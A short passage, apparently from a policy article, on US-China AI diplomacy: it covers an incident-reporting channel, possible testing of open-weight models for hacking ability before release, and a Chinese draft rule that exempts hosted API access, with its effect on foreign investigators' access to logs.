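Foreign pressure could still help if it supported something Beijing already wanted. In September the United States and China set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI. The 2015 hacking agreement suggests a narrow request is most likely to succeed. China might agree to test models for hacking ability before their weights are published, since its own companies would benefit, but it is unlikely to give up open models altogether.

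The October draft exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, so Chinese companies could keep selling access to their best models abroad while running them on their own servers. Hosting the models this way would make misuse easier to trace, but if the logs were in China, South Korean police investigating the next bank attack would need the Chinese government's permission to see them.
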